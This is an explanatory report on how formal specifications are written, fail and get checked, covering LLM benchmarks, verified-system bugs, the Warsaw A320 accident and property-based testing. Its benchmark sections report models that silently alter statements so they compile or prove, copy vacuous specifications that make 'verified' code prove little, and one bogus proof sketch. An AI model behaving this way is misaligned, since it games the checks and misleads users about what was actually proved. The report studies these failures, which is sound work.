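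Li and colleagues' prompt largely explains this, because it gives the model an example to follow whose method has no postcondition. The example instead lists expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude appears to have copied the pattern, so Dafny proved only what was left, such as that the programs terminate. The result therefore shows a problem with the metric more than with the model, since readers may take "99.1% verified" to mean that the programs behave correctly, when Dafny proved little about their behaviour.

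The 1.9% figure also makes the results look slightly worse than they were, because another 3.4% of the accepted samples had a postcondition written directly into the method rather than referring to a separate definition. Such a postcondition can be good, and using a named predicate doesn't guarantee a good one, since the predicate can be true of everything.

The researchers' own system is stricter and accepts a component only if its postcondition refers to a defined predicate or function. They ran it on two sets of tasks in Rust, where 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed hidden tests. If the tools worked properly and the tests were right, these programs met specifications that didn't capture the task. But mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test harness or the tests would also cause failures, and the researchers didn't separate the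 causes.

Examples from *VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, show how such specifications fall short. In one, the model replaced a precondition with `True`, which dropped every restriction in the task description. In another, the task was to return the digits of a number in reverse order, and the model's postcondition did not forbid leading zeros. For the number 12, it allowed [2,1,0], which stands for 012, as well as the correct [2,1].

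### Corrections nobody asked for

Models that translate English into formal statements sometimes silently correct the user's mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. They used a model to make each step false, had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, and ran an automatic prover on the translations. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translation must have changed the meaning.

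One correct step says that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. The altered step says 51. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, print what the translation system Kimina made of it:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is always false, and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one here. A contradictory precondition has the same fault. When the step was correct, Kimina rightly made x a real number.

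Cornish and colleagues found many such silent corrections in all four systems trained specifically to translate into Lean. The system that was best at translating correct steps also made the most silent corrections on the harder problems. These systems probably make them because developers train them to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

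The compiler can push a system in the same direction. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices with incompatible sizes. Such a statement doesn't compile in Lean, and the system kept revising its translation until it compiled, which removed the student's error.

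*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how compiler feedback affects an agent's translations of mathematics into Lean. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, translated 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two other model runs, acting as judges, both graded it at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and 45 passed the judges. When the agent could read the compiler's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the judges from 9 to 76.

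With all its tools, the agent got 87.2% of the 227 statements to compile and 57.7% past the judges. (Tolmach and Klaus, writing in September 2026, quote the study's figures as 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So nearly a quarter of the statements became valid Lean with a different meaning.

Some of these errors are hard to spot. One textbook statement says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The statement takes for granted that the matrices have inverses, but the Lean translation left that assumption out. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every assumption in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three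 human reviewers still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

### Reciting the textbook

A specification can also describe the standard version of a system when the user's version is unusual. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests this by giving a model the source code of an existing system and requiring the model to describe the system's behaviour in Lamport's language TLA+.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* explains the motive for the benchmark. Its creators had asked Claude to specify Etcd, a distributed database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. The result looked polished and passed the automatic checks, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

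The benchmark therefore checks whether each specification allows the steps that the real system took in recorded runs. Across eleven models, the specifications scored close to 100% for syntax, but averaged about 46% for conformance to the real system and 41% on the properties the system should have. In one specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, Claude Sonnet had each server add every vote it received to a set. In the real code, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The specification kept votes that ZooKeeper discards, which can change the outcome of an election.

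SysMoBench's scores, unlike the others, measure whether a description matches an existing program, so a perfect score would mean that the description reproduced the program's bugs too. But the mistake would be just as damaging in a specification of intent, because a user who wanted something unusual would get the standard version.

The average also covers only models working without tools. The SIGOPS article reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the source code themselves, are already strong at this work, and that the team's own agent gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks. That agent may not do as well elsewhere, since its developers also designed the benchmark, but the low average clearly isn't a fixed limit.

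### Specifications compared with code

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing how well a model writes specifications with how well it writes code. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked models to write preconditions and postconditions in Verus. They extended Verus to run the specifications like programs, then checked whether each one accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Many of the test cases came from competitors who had tried to break one another's programs.

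Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the faults with a simpler task: finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k isn't there. One faulty specification forbids repeated numbers in the list, and another doesn't require the list to be sorted. A third rejects the answer −1, and a fourth accepts any position where k occurs, not just the first.

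GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification for each of 187 problems that allow only one correct output per input. It solved 153 of the same problems in Python, so it evidently understood most of them well enough to program them.

The 187 problems don't show that specifications are four times as hard to get right as code. They include only cases where the specification had failed, so they leave out any where the model got the specification right and the code wrong. Models have also been trained on far more Python than Verus, and the specification had to reject invalid inputs, which the program could ignore. When the tests checked only whether the specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 76.6% of the problems.

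In *Verified but Vacuous*, the stricter system produced 1,545 verified samples on the larger set of Rust tasks, and 1,316 of them also passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then applied the benchmark's further checks, which include running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs, and only 535 of the 1,316 passed. Some of the other 781 may have had an acceptable precondition that differed from the expected one. Even so, correct programs with doubtful specifications seem to have been more common here than incorrect programs.

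A model that sees a faulty program while writing its specification can also copy the program's error into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a specification that was both valid and consistent with the written requirement. Most of the specifications that wrongly accepted a program reproduced its error, rather than just being too weak to rule it out.

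These results partly support the sceptics. On small tasks, a first attempt at a formal specification is at least as likely to be wrong as a first attempt at the code, and probably more likely. Someone who proves a program correct against an unexamined specification therefore has good reason to doubt the proof's value.

These results don't show that specifications will always have this problem, since many of the faults were slips of notation and newer models make far fewer errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave their textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, about 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review of these found only 4 real errors. The review didn't cover the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training,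 but the improvement is so large that these probably don't explain all of it.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

Most of these tasks already spell out much of what the program must do. A Codeforces problem states its valid inputs, required outputs and edge cases, because thousands of competitors have to solve it from the text alone. People who want a program rarely provide that much detail. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether it matters more that items leave in the order they arrived or that one stalled part can't hold up the rest, and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. In a benchmark, these questions are already settled, so the scores can't show whether a model would have settled them as the user wanted.

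Benchmarks also need a substitute for the user, such as a reference specification, a set of tests or a judge, and the substitute can be wrong. Half of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong. In the review of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 50 of the 54 rejections came from errors by the judge, defects in the textbook statements or both. As models improve, a low score is more likely to reflect a fault in the substitute.

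The tasks are narrow, too. HumanEval, MBPP and Codeforces consist of short, self-contained problems that have been public for years. SysMoBench uses real systems, but a review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) points out that most of its seven distributed systems are variations on one problem, getting a group of computers to agree. A model can do well on that problem because its training covered it, and still do badly on a company's billing rules, which were not in its training data.

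In one respect, the benchmarks probably make specifications look worse than they need to be. Agarwal and colleagues gave each agent 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and nobody reviewed the result before it was scored. Tolmach and Klaus report that the specification of the seL4 kernel took years of expert work. Error rates for quick drafts are a poor predictor of the quality of a specification that people have revised for years while trying to prove a program against it.

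## Assumptions about the world outside the program

Even if a specification has none of these faults and the code meets it, the user may still not get what they wanted. Users usually want something to happen outside the computer, but a specification can only constrain what a program does with its own inputs and outputs.

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how the two are connected. In the terms of Jackson and Zave (1995), a requirement R is a relationship that somebody wants to hold in the world. A specification S is a restricted kind of requirement. It mentions only things that the program shares with its surroundings, such as sensor readings and control signals, and it constrains only those that the program controls. Domain knowledge K describes how the surroundings behave, whatever the program does. The specification does its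 job if

S, K ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from S and K together. If K is false, a program can meet S perfectly and R can still fail.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates this with a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement, R, is that the brake comes off exactly when the driver wants to start. The program can't observe what the driver wants, but it can read the engine speed, so the specification, S, is that it releases the brake when that reading goes up. K must then include the assumptions that the reading goes up exactly when the engine speeds up, that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator exactly when they want to start.

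The engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the car could release its brake while the driver is waiting for a passenger. No check of the code against S would find anything wrong. One remedy is to change S so that the brake releases when the driver presses a button, because S then no longer depends on the false part of K.

Jackson (1997) says in *The meaning of requirements* that a specification should tell programmers enough to build the program without knowing more about its surroundings. This makes the work easier to divide, but programmers who know only the specification are unlikely to notice if its assumptions about those surroundings are false.

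### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died.

The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, engine thrust reversers, and ground spoilers, which are panels that cut the wings' lift. Using the reversers or ground spoilers in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft locks them until its sensors indicate that it has landed. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed. The spoilers unlocked either under that same condition or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. These rules were S. R was that the crew could brake once the plane had landed, and K was that a plane that has landed meets these conditions.

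The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the crew believed the plane had landed. But the plane was still moving fast enough for the wings to carry much of its weight, and the left shock absorber didn't compress for another nine seconds. By then the plane was 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers now worked as designed, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The plane left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

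Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests a different false assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. This assumption fails when tyres slide on a film of water. Sliding lengthened the stopping distance but doesn't explain the nine-second delay. That is because the reversers didn't depend on wheel speed and stayed locked until the left leg was compressed.

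Investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew rather than the braking rules. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots when they could still have abandoned the landing. In Jackson and Zave's terms, K also included an assumption about how pilots would behave, which the aircraft had no way to enforce.

The A320 flight manual gave "touch down" as a condition for extending the spoilers, without distinguishing the event from the sensors' report of it. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin proposes giving each its own name, a precaution that would apply to any such system. Someone would then have to write down the assumption that the two always agree, and others could ask when they might not.

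### Bugs in verified systems

Software with machine-checked proofs also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program (K). For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems. IronFleet and Verdi each keep a group of servers in agreement. Chapar stores data on several servers and is meant to prevent anyone from seeing an effect without its cause. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the systems with faults such as duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

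| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported every program as correct |
| Link to the surrounding system | 11 | Verdi crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |

Chapar had a typical bug of the third kind. Suppose one user sets an entry to "NA" and then to "Request", and a second user sees "Request" and posts "Reply". If the network delivers the first message again, the server changes the entry back to "NA", and a third user can see the reply but not the request. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its unverified code used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The developers correctly responded that their guarantee holds if communication works as they formally described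 it, but users can still get the wrong result when it doesn't.

The proof didn't cover memory use, and one of the 11 bugs made verified code run out of memory and crash. A function in Verdi called itself once for every log entry that another server was missing, and it crashed when that server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The specification bugs are less clear-cut. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew that their specification didn't cover repeated requests, and they didn't consider this a bug.

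The researchers found no mistakes in how the three verified systems carried out their protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate. They counted 12 such mistakes in a year of bug reports about four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many real users. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to program, so the proofs probably prevented protocol errors. The bugs that remained in the verified systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code connecting the verified part to everything else, which leaves much less code to check.

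### The attack on WPA2

A proof about one part of a system can also depend on how other parts use that part's result. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

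The device starts using the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no answer, it sends that message again, so an attacker can force a repeat by blocking the answer. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different.

The encryption combines each packet with a mask computed from the key and the counter. If ⊕ is the operation that compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, then packets p and q with the same mask m become p ⊕ m and q ⊕ m. Combining these cancels the mask:

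(p ⊕ m) ⊕ (q ⊕ m) = p ⊕ q

An attacker who knows p can therefore work out q. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 proof remains correct. But the encryption is safe only if a device never reuses a counter value with the same key, and the proof didn't cover how often a device installs the key.

### When the model differs from the code

Many proofs are about a mathematical model of a program instead of its actual code. They depend on the program behaving like the model, an assumption that has nothing to do with the physical world.

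In 2026, Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, described a case where this assumption failed. Monad accepts transactions before executing them, so it has to use a balance that is three blocks old to check whether the sender can pay the fee. If the sender has spent the money since, the chain could halt. Monad therefore generally reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. In July 2025 the company modelled this design in the proof assistant Rocq and proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The work took four person-weeks and exposed a mistake in the design, which protected only the sender's balance even though a transaction can sometimes drain other accounts.

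The C++ code came later and had a bug that the model couldn't show. To save time, Monad executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances, and repeats a transaction if a balance it relied on turns out to be wrong. A separate change had relaxed this rule, so code that needed an exact balance had to record that it did. The new reserve check didn't record this properly. On the test network, a transaction eventually ran short of funds and crashed one node. The bug depended on timing, so other nodes didn't crash. The company fixed the bug long before the main network launched.

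It later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and it believes doing so earlier would have caught the bug. The model was also useful to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed the bug in repeated trials when given the code and the design document. When given a formal specification of the function, Claude first produced a bogus proof sketch, but it found the bug when asked for a counterexample. This is only one bug, but it fits the defenders' claim that a second description helps expose mistakes.

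A model written by an AI system needs even more care. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, warn that a language model translating code into Lean may leave out an error path, and proofs about the translation won't reveal the omission. Language models' low average conformance scores on SysMoBench show that the worry is realistic. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator that follows a formal definition of the programming language, because fixing one of its rules fixes every translation that uses it. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This would have caught Monad's bug only if the test had reproduced the unlucky timing.

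Working from a formal definition of a programming language can also correct programmers' assumptions about it. While trying to prove its Monad code correct, Category Labs found that some of it read past the end of one 32-byte array into the next. Although the arrays sit side by side in memory, the C++ standard leaves the result of such a read undefined, and compilers may assume that it never happens. In a small demonstration by the company, a program with the same kind of fault set a memory cell to 0 and then reported that it contained 123.

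### Whether proof can reach the physical world

Some philosophers think such failures are unavoidable. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that a program acts in the world but relies on a model that leaves out almost everything about it. His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification, which is also only a description, matches the world.

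James Fetzer argued in 1988 that verification can't guarantee what a running program will do. He reasoned that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are mathematical objects. But a running program, he said, is a physical process, and people can only learn how a physical process behaves by observing it, which never gives certainty.

Both arguments are sound within their scope, and Jackson and Zave's scheme is consistent with them. Logic can show that R follows from S and K, but not that K is true. Even stating K requires informal explanations of what each formal term refers to in the world, which Jackson calls designations.

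However, engineers are never certain about the physical world, and they still benefit from calculating how much a bridge can carry if the steel is as strong as they assume. They can then test the steel. Defenders of verification similarly reply to Smith and Fetzer that if a proof lists its assumptions, people can inspect the list, test the assumptions and monitor them while the program runs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the assumptions behind verified systems, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might detect a smaller share of new ones.

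### A published list of assumptions

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), which the Ethereum Foundation published in May, gives a detailed example. It reviews SP1 Hypercube, a system that imitates a standard RISC-V processor and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. The system's developer, Succinct Labs, had announced Lean proofs covering 62 processor instructions. Gunton listed every axiom and hypothesis those proofs depend on.

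One axiom is that an optional memory-protection feature is off. With the feature on, SP1 could execute instructions without checking that they belong to the loaded program. This assumption is easy to monitor because it concerns a single flag.

Another assumption hid a bug. The instruction JALR adds two numbers, sets the lowest bit of the sum to 0 and jumps to the resulting address, so 1000 and 5 should lead to address 1004. SP1 left out the middle step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4, so it crashed on 1005. The Lean theorem didn't cover this case because it also assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4. According to a comment beside the assumption, it could be proved for a newer version of SP1.

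Standard RISC-V tests revealed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. Gunton considers the practical effect limited, because compilers almost never produce such jumps and the bug couldn't make SP1 accept a wrong result. Writing down the assumption didn't prevent the bug, but it showed exactly which inputs the proof left out, so anyone who had checked whether a legal program could violate the assumption would have found the problem.

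Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent ask that sort of question about all the theorems. A copying error had made the theorem for one comparison instruction assume that the same number was both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. The theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory compared them with the rule for loading one byte. Several other proofs were missing or unfinished. In the end, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

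A proof assistant such as Lean helps with this work because it won't accept a theorem unless every assumption the proof uses is stated or already proved. Van Lamsweerde describes a systematic way to question these assumptions by negating each one and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. For the handbrake, this means asking what could speed up the engine when nobody is pressing the accelerator.

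Neither method helps much with things the model leaves out altogether. Verdi's memory limits, Monad's parallel execution and the moon over Greenland would not have appeared on a list of assumptions drawn from the model, because the model had no terms for them. People can still discover such omissions by running the whole system where failure does little harm, as Category Labs did when a node crashed on its test network.

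## Specifying only some properties

Omissions matter less if the writer of a specification never meant to cover everything. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing argued for such partial specifications in *Lightweight Formal Methods* (1996). They held that outside safety-critical work, full verification costs too much and catching errors early is a more realistic goal. They recommended modelling only the parts of a system that justify the cost, in languages simple enough for tools to analyse automatically. The analysis could look for errors without trying to prove that none exist. Several partial specifications could cover different aspects of a large system, as long as someone could check that they were consistent.

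Specifying only some properties is probably the best answer to Spolsky, who assumed that a specification has to define everything. Someone who writes down two or three properties that are easy to state and harmful to violate has much less to get wrong.

### How property-based testing works

Checking such properties on real code takes little effort with property-based testing. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell, and most widely used programming languages now have something similar, such as Hypothesis for Python.

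Suppose a programmer writes a simple text compressor that replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and the length of the run, so "aaab" becomes "a3b". The decompressor reads each character together with any digits that follow it. A test in Hypothesis takes three lines:

```python
@given(text())
def test_round_trip(x):
    assert decompress(compress(x)) == x
```

The generator, `text()`, produces random strings. The last line is the property, which Hypothesis checks on 100 strings by default. One of them might be "kk7Q". The compressor turns it into "k27Q", which the decompressor reads as 27 k's and a Q, so the property fails.

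The tool then shrinks the failing input by trying simpler versions. "k7Q" still fails, and so does "k7", which comes back as seven k's. Removing either remaining character makes the test pass, so the tool can report "k7". This points to the cause: the decompressor mistakes a digit in the text for the length of a run.

A programmer choosing examples by hand might have tried only letters. The test also needs no expected outputs, so the computer can generate as many inputs as time allows. But the test finds a bug only if the generator produces an input that triggers it. If a bug appears only after 1,000 identical characters in a row, random strings will almost never trigger it, and the programmer has to think of generating long runs.

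### Kinds of property

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues write in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) that programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests because meaningful properties are hard to identify. They give an AI agent a list of common patterns to look for. Four of them follow, each with a wrong function that would pass.

| Kind | Example | A wrong function that passes |
|---|---|---|
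| Invariant | `set(sort(x)) == set(x)` | `sort` returns the list unchanged |
| Round trip | `decode(encode(x)) == x` | both functions return their input unchanged |
| Agreement with a reference model | `fast_sort(x) == slow_sort(x)` | `fast_sort` has the same mistake as `slow_sort` |
| Known relation between outputs | `sin(π - x) = sin(x)` | `sin` always returns 0 |

The reference model is the most demanding of the four because it specifies every output. It requires a second program, but that program can be slow and simple. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, who created Lean, recommends writing an inefficient program that is obviously correct, then having AI write a fast one and prove the two equivalent.

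A known relation between a program's outputs is useful when nobody can say what the right output is. For example, no one can list the correct results of a web search, but adding a filter to the search should never increase the number of results.

### The round trip in lean-zip

The round trip is a strong property for a compressor, because it fails whenever either function loses or garbles information. But a program that just copies its input also passes. We can't fix this by requiring the compressor to shorten every input, because by the same counting argument that limits short specifications, two inputs would have to share an output, and no decompressor could restore both. A requirement to save space therefore has to be about typical files, and someone has to decide which files are typical.

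The lean-zip project shows how far the round trip goes in practice. Kim Morrison, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved that for every input x under one gigabyte and every compression level ℓ,

decompress(compress(x, ℓ)) = x

De Moura describes the size limit as a by-product of how Claude built the proof.

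Two functions that copy their input would also satisfy this theorem, and so would a pair that used a private format no other program could read. The existing tests guard against both, while the proof covers the unusual inputs that tests miss.

A full specification of the format would be much more work. Senjak (2018) wrote one for Deflate, the compression method inside zlib, partly because the official standard is hard to read and confusing in places. Senjak had nothing more authoritative to verify it against, and so tested it on a standard collection of files. The round-trip property is much easier to validate because almost anyone who uses a compressor can see that it should hold.

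The property also stays the same when the code changes. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that AI agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip and could keep a change only if the proof still worked. Lean-zip now compresses a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version in Rust, though some other libraries are faster. The project needs a separate benchmark for speed because the proof doesn't measure it.

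*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an April 2026 test in which the blogger had Claude attack lean-zip without telling it that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours and 105 million runs on generated inputs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, where an overflow in a size calculation could make it allocate a 23-byte buffer for an enormous amount of data. The other was in lean-zip's unverified archive reader, which crashed on a 156-byte file that was labeled as containing several billion gigabytes.

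Lean prevents many memory errors in any program, which probably explains their absence here more than the round-trip theorem does. The theorem covers only what the decompressor does with the compressor's output, so it doesn't apply when an attacker sends bytes that no compressor would produce.

### Four properties of a decoding table

Adding properties can make a specification look complete when it isn't. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from Zstandard, a compression format. Its decompressor moves between numbered states. For each state, a table lists a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number. The decompressor adds the value of those bits to the base number to get the next state.

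In an example with 16 states, five belong to the symbol B. These lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15 respectively, so exactly one B state leads to any given next state. The compressor depends on this because any symbol may have to follow B.

The blogger wrote a function that builds such tables, then had language models prove four properties of it:

- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has as many states as its frequency requires.
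- Every entry leads to a state that exists.
- For each symbol in use, exactly one of its states leads to any given next state.

The proofs took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although the models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

All four properties apply only if the function returns a table, so a function that always reports failure satisfies them. A function that gives each symbol the right number of states but arranges them differently from the standard also satisfies them, and a decompressor using it would misread other people's files. The standard includes three sample tables, which the blogger uses as ordinary tests. These tests catch the function that always fails and would very probably catch a different arrangement.

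### Storage and access control at Amazon

Amazon has used partial specifications on much larger programs. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (2021), Bornholt and colleagues describe how they validated ShardStore, a program of more than 40,000 lines of Rust that stores data on disks for Amazon's cloud storage service. They wrote a simple reference model for each main component. For instance, ShardStore's index uses an elaborate on-disk structure to record where data is, while the model of the index uses an ordinary table in memory. A testing tool ran random sequences of operations on both and compared the results.

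An exact match would be too strict after a power failure, since any storage system may lose data it was still writing. The team therefore required only that ShardStore keep the data it had reported as safely stored. For operations running at the same time, they used other tools that try different orderings.

The reference models were about 1% the size of the code, compared with more than half for seL4's specification. The work kept 16 issues out of production, some of them involving rare combinations of crashes and timing. This is good evidence that partial specifications find serious bugs, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Testing also gives a weaker guarantee than seL4's proof.

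Amazon used both proof and testing to develop Cedar, its language for access rules. The developers wrote a model of Cedar in a verification language and proved properties of it, for example that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They then used differential testing, running the model and the production code on the same random inputs and looking for differences. They also tested properties of the parts they hadn't modelled.

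According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), by Disselkoen and colleagues, the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks access rules for errors before anyone uses them. Differential and property-based testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. A team that had stopped after the proofs would have missed most of these bugs. The proofs concerned the model and most of the testing concerned the code, so the counts don't show which method is more effective.

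### Agents that write properties

AI agents can now suggest properties. Maaz and colleagues built an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that reads a package's code and documentation, looks for properties its developers claim it has, and tests them with Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the test is wrong before reporting a bug.

On 100 Python packages, the agent wrote 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers reviewed a random 50 and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% were both real and worth reporting to the developers. These figures are uncertain, since the reviewers often disagreed at first and the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 42% to 70%. The sample also came from the 80% of reports that Claude scored highest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 described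 real bugs.

One report concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should never be negative, but some were. Anthropic notes that Claude's proposed fix was wrong and that the researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation. Testing that the numbers were never negative had exposed the bug even though Claude didn't understand its cause.

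Another report was about a function that computes the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter falls on a Sunday, and found years in which the function's date for the Julian calendar didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ, but agreed that it was confusing. In another case, the agent expected a class called LookupDict to behave like a Python dictionary, but its maintainer had already said that it wasn't meant to. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't tell a bug from an unusual design choice. It can show that code contradicts a plausible reading of its name or documentation, but someone who knows the intent has to decide whether the code or the reading is wrong.

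Agents have improved quickly. In 2023 Vikram and colleagues asked language models to turn the documentation of 40 Python functions into property-based tests, and the best results captured at most 21% of the documented properties. By September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus had reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. This led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for bugs that depended on timing. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a related method, in which language models must write down their assumptions about a program so that a tool can try to find cases where those assumptions fail.

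### Proofs that programs don't crash

Some properties don't have to be inferred, because nearly everyone wants them. A library that reads images shouldn't crash or write outside its own memory, whatever file it receives. Fuzzing relies on such properties to detect failures when it runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes many open-source libraries.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned some of these tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. A fuzz test passes arbitrary bytes to a library through a piece of code called an entry point, and may include assertions about the results. For 239 such entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every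 input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

The existing tests supplied the specification for each library, so nobody had to write a new one. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

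The guarantee covers only the tested entry points, not everything a library can do, and Claude couldn't prove the property for some targets. EconoTimes and OpenNET both stress that the libraries may still have other bugs. The guarantee also assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which it doesn't cover, but that may change. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering an entire x86 Linux program.

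The property is also a very weak description of what a library is for. An XML reader that ignored its input and exited immediately would never crash. This matters less for libraries that people already use, because users would notice if one did nothing. It matters more for the patches, because a patch that stops a crash by rejecting some valid files would pass unless an assertion in the fuzz test happened to catch it.

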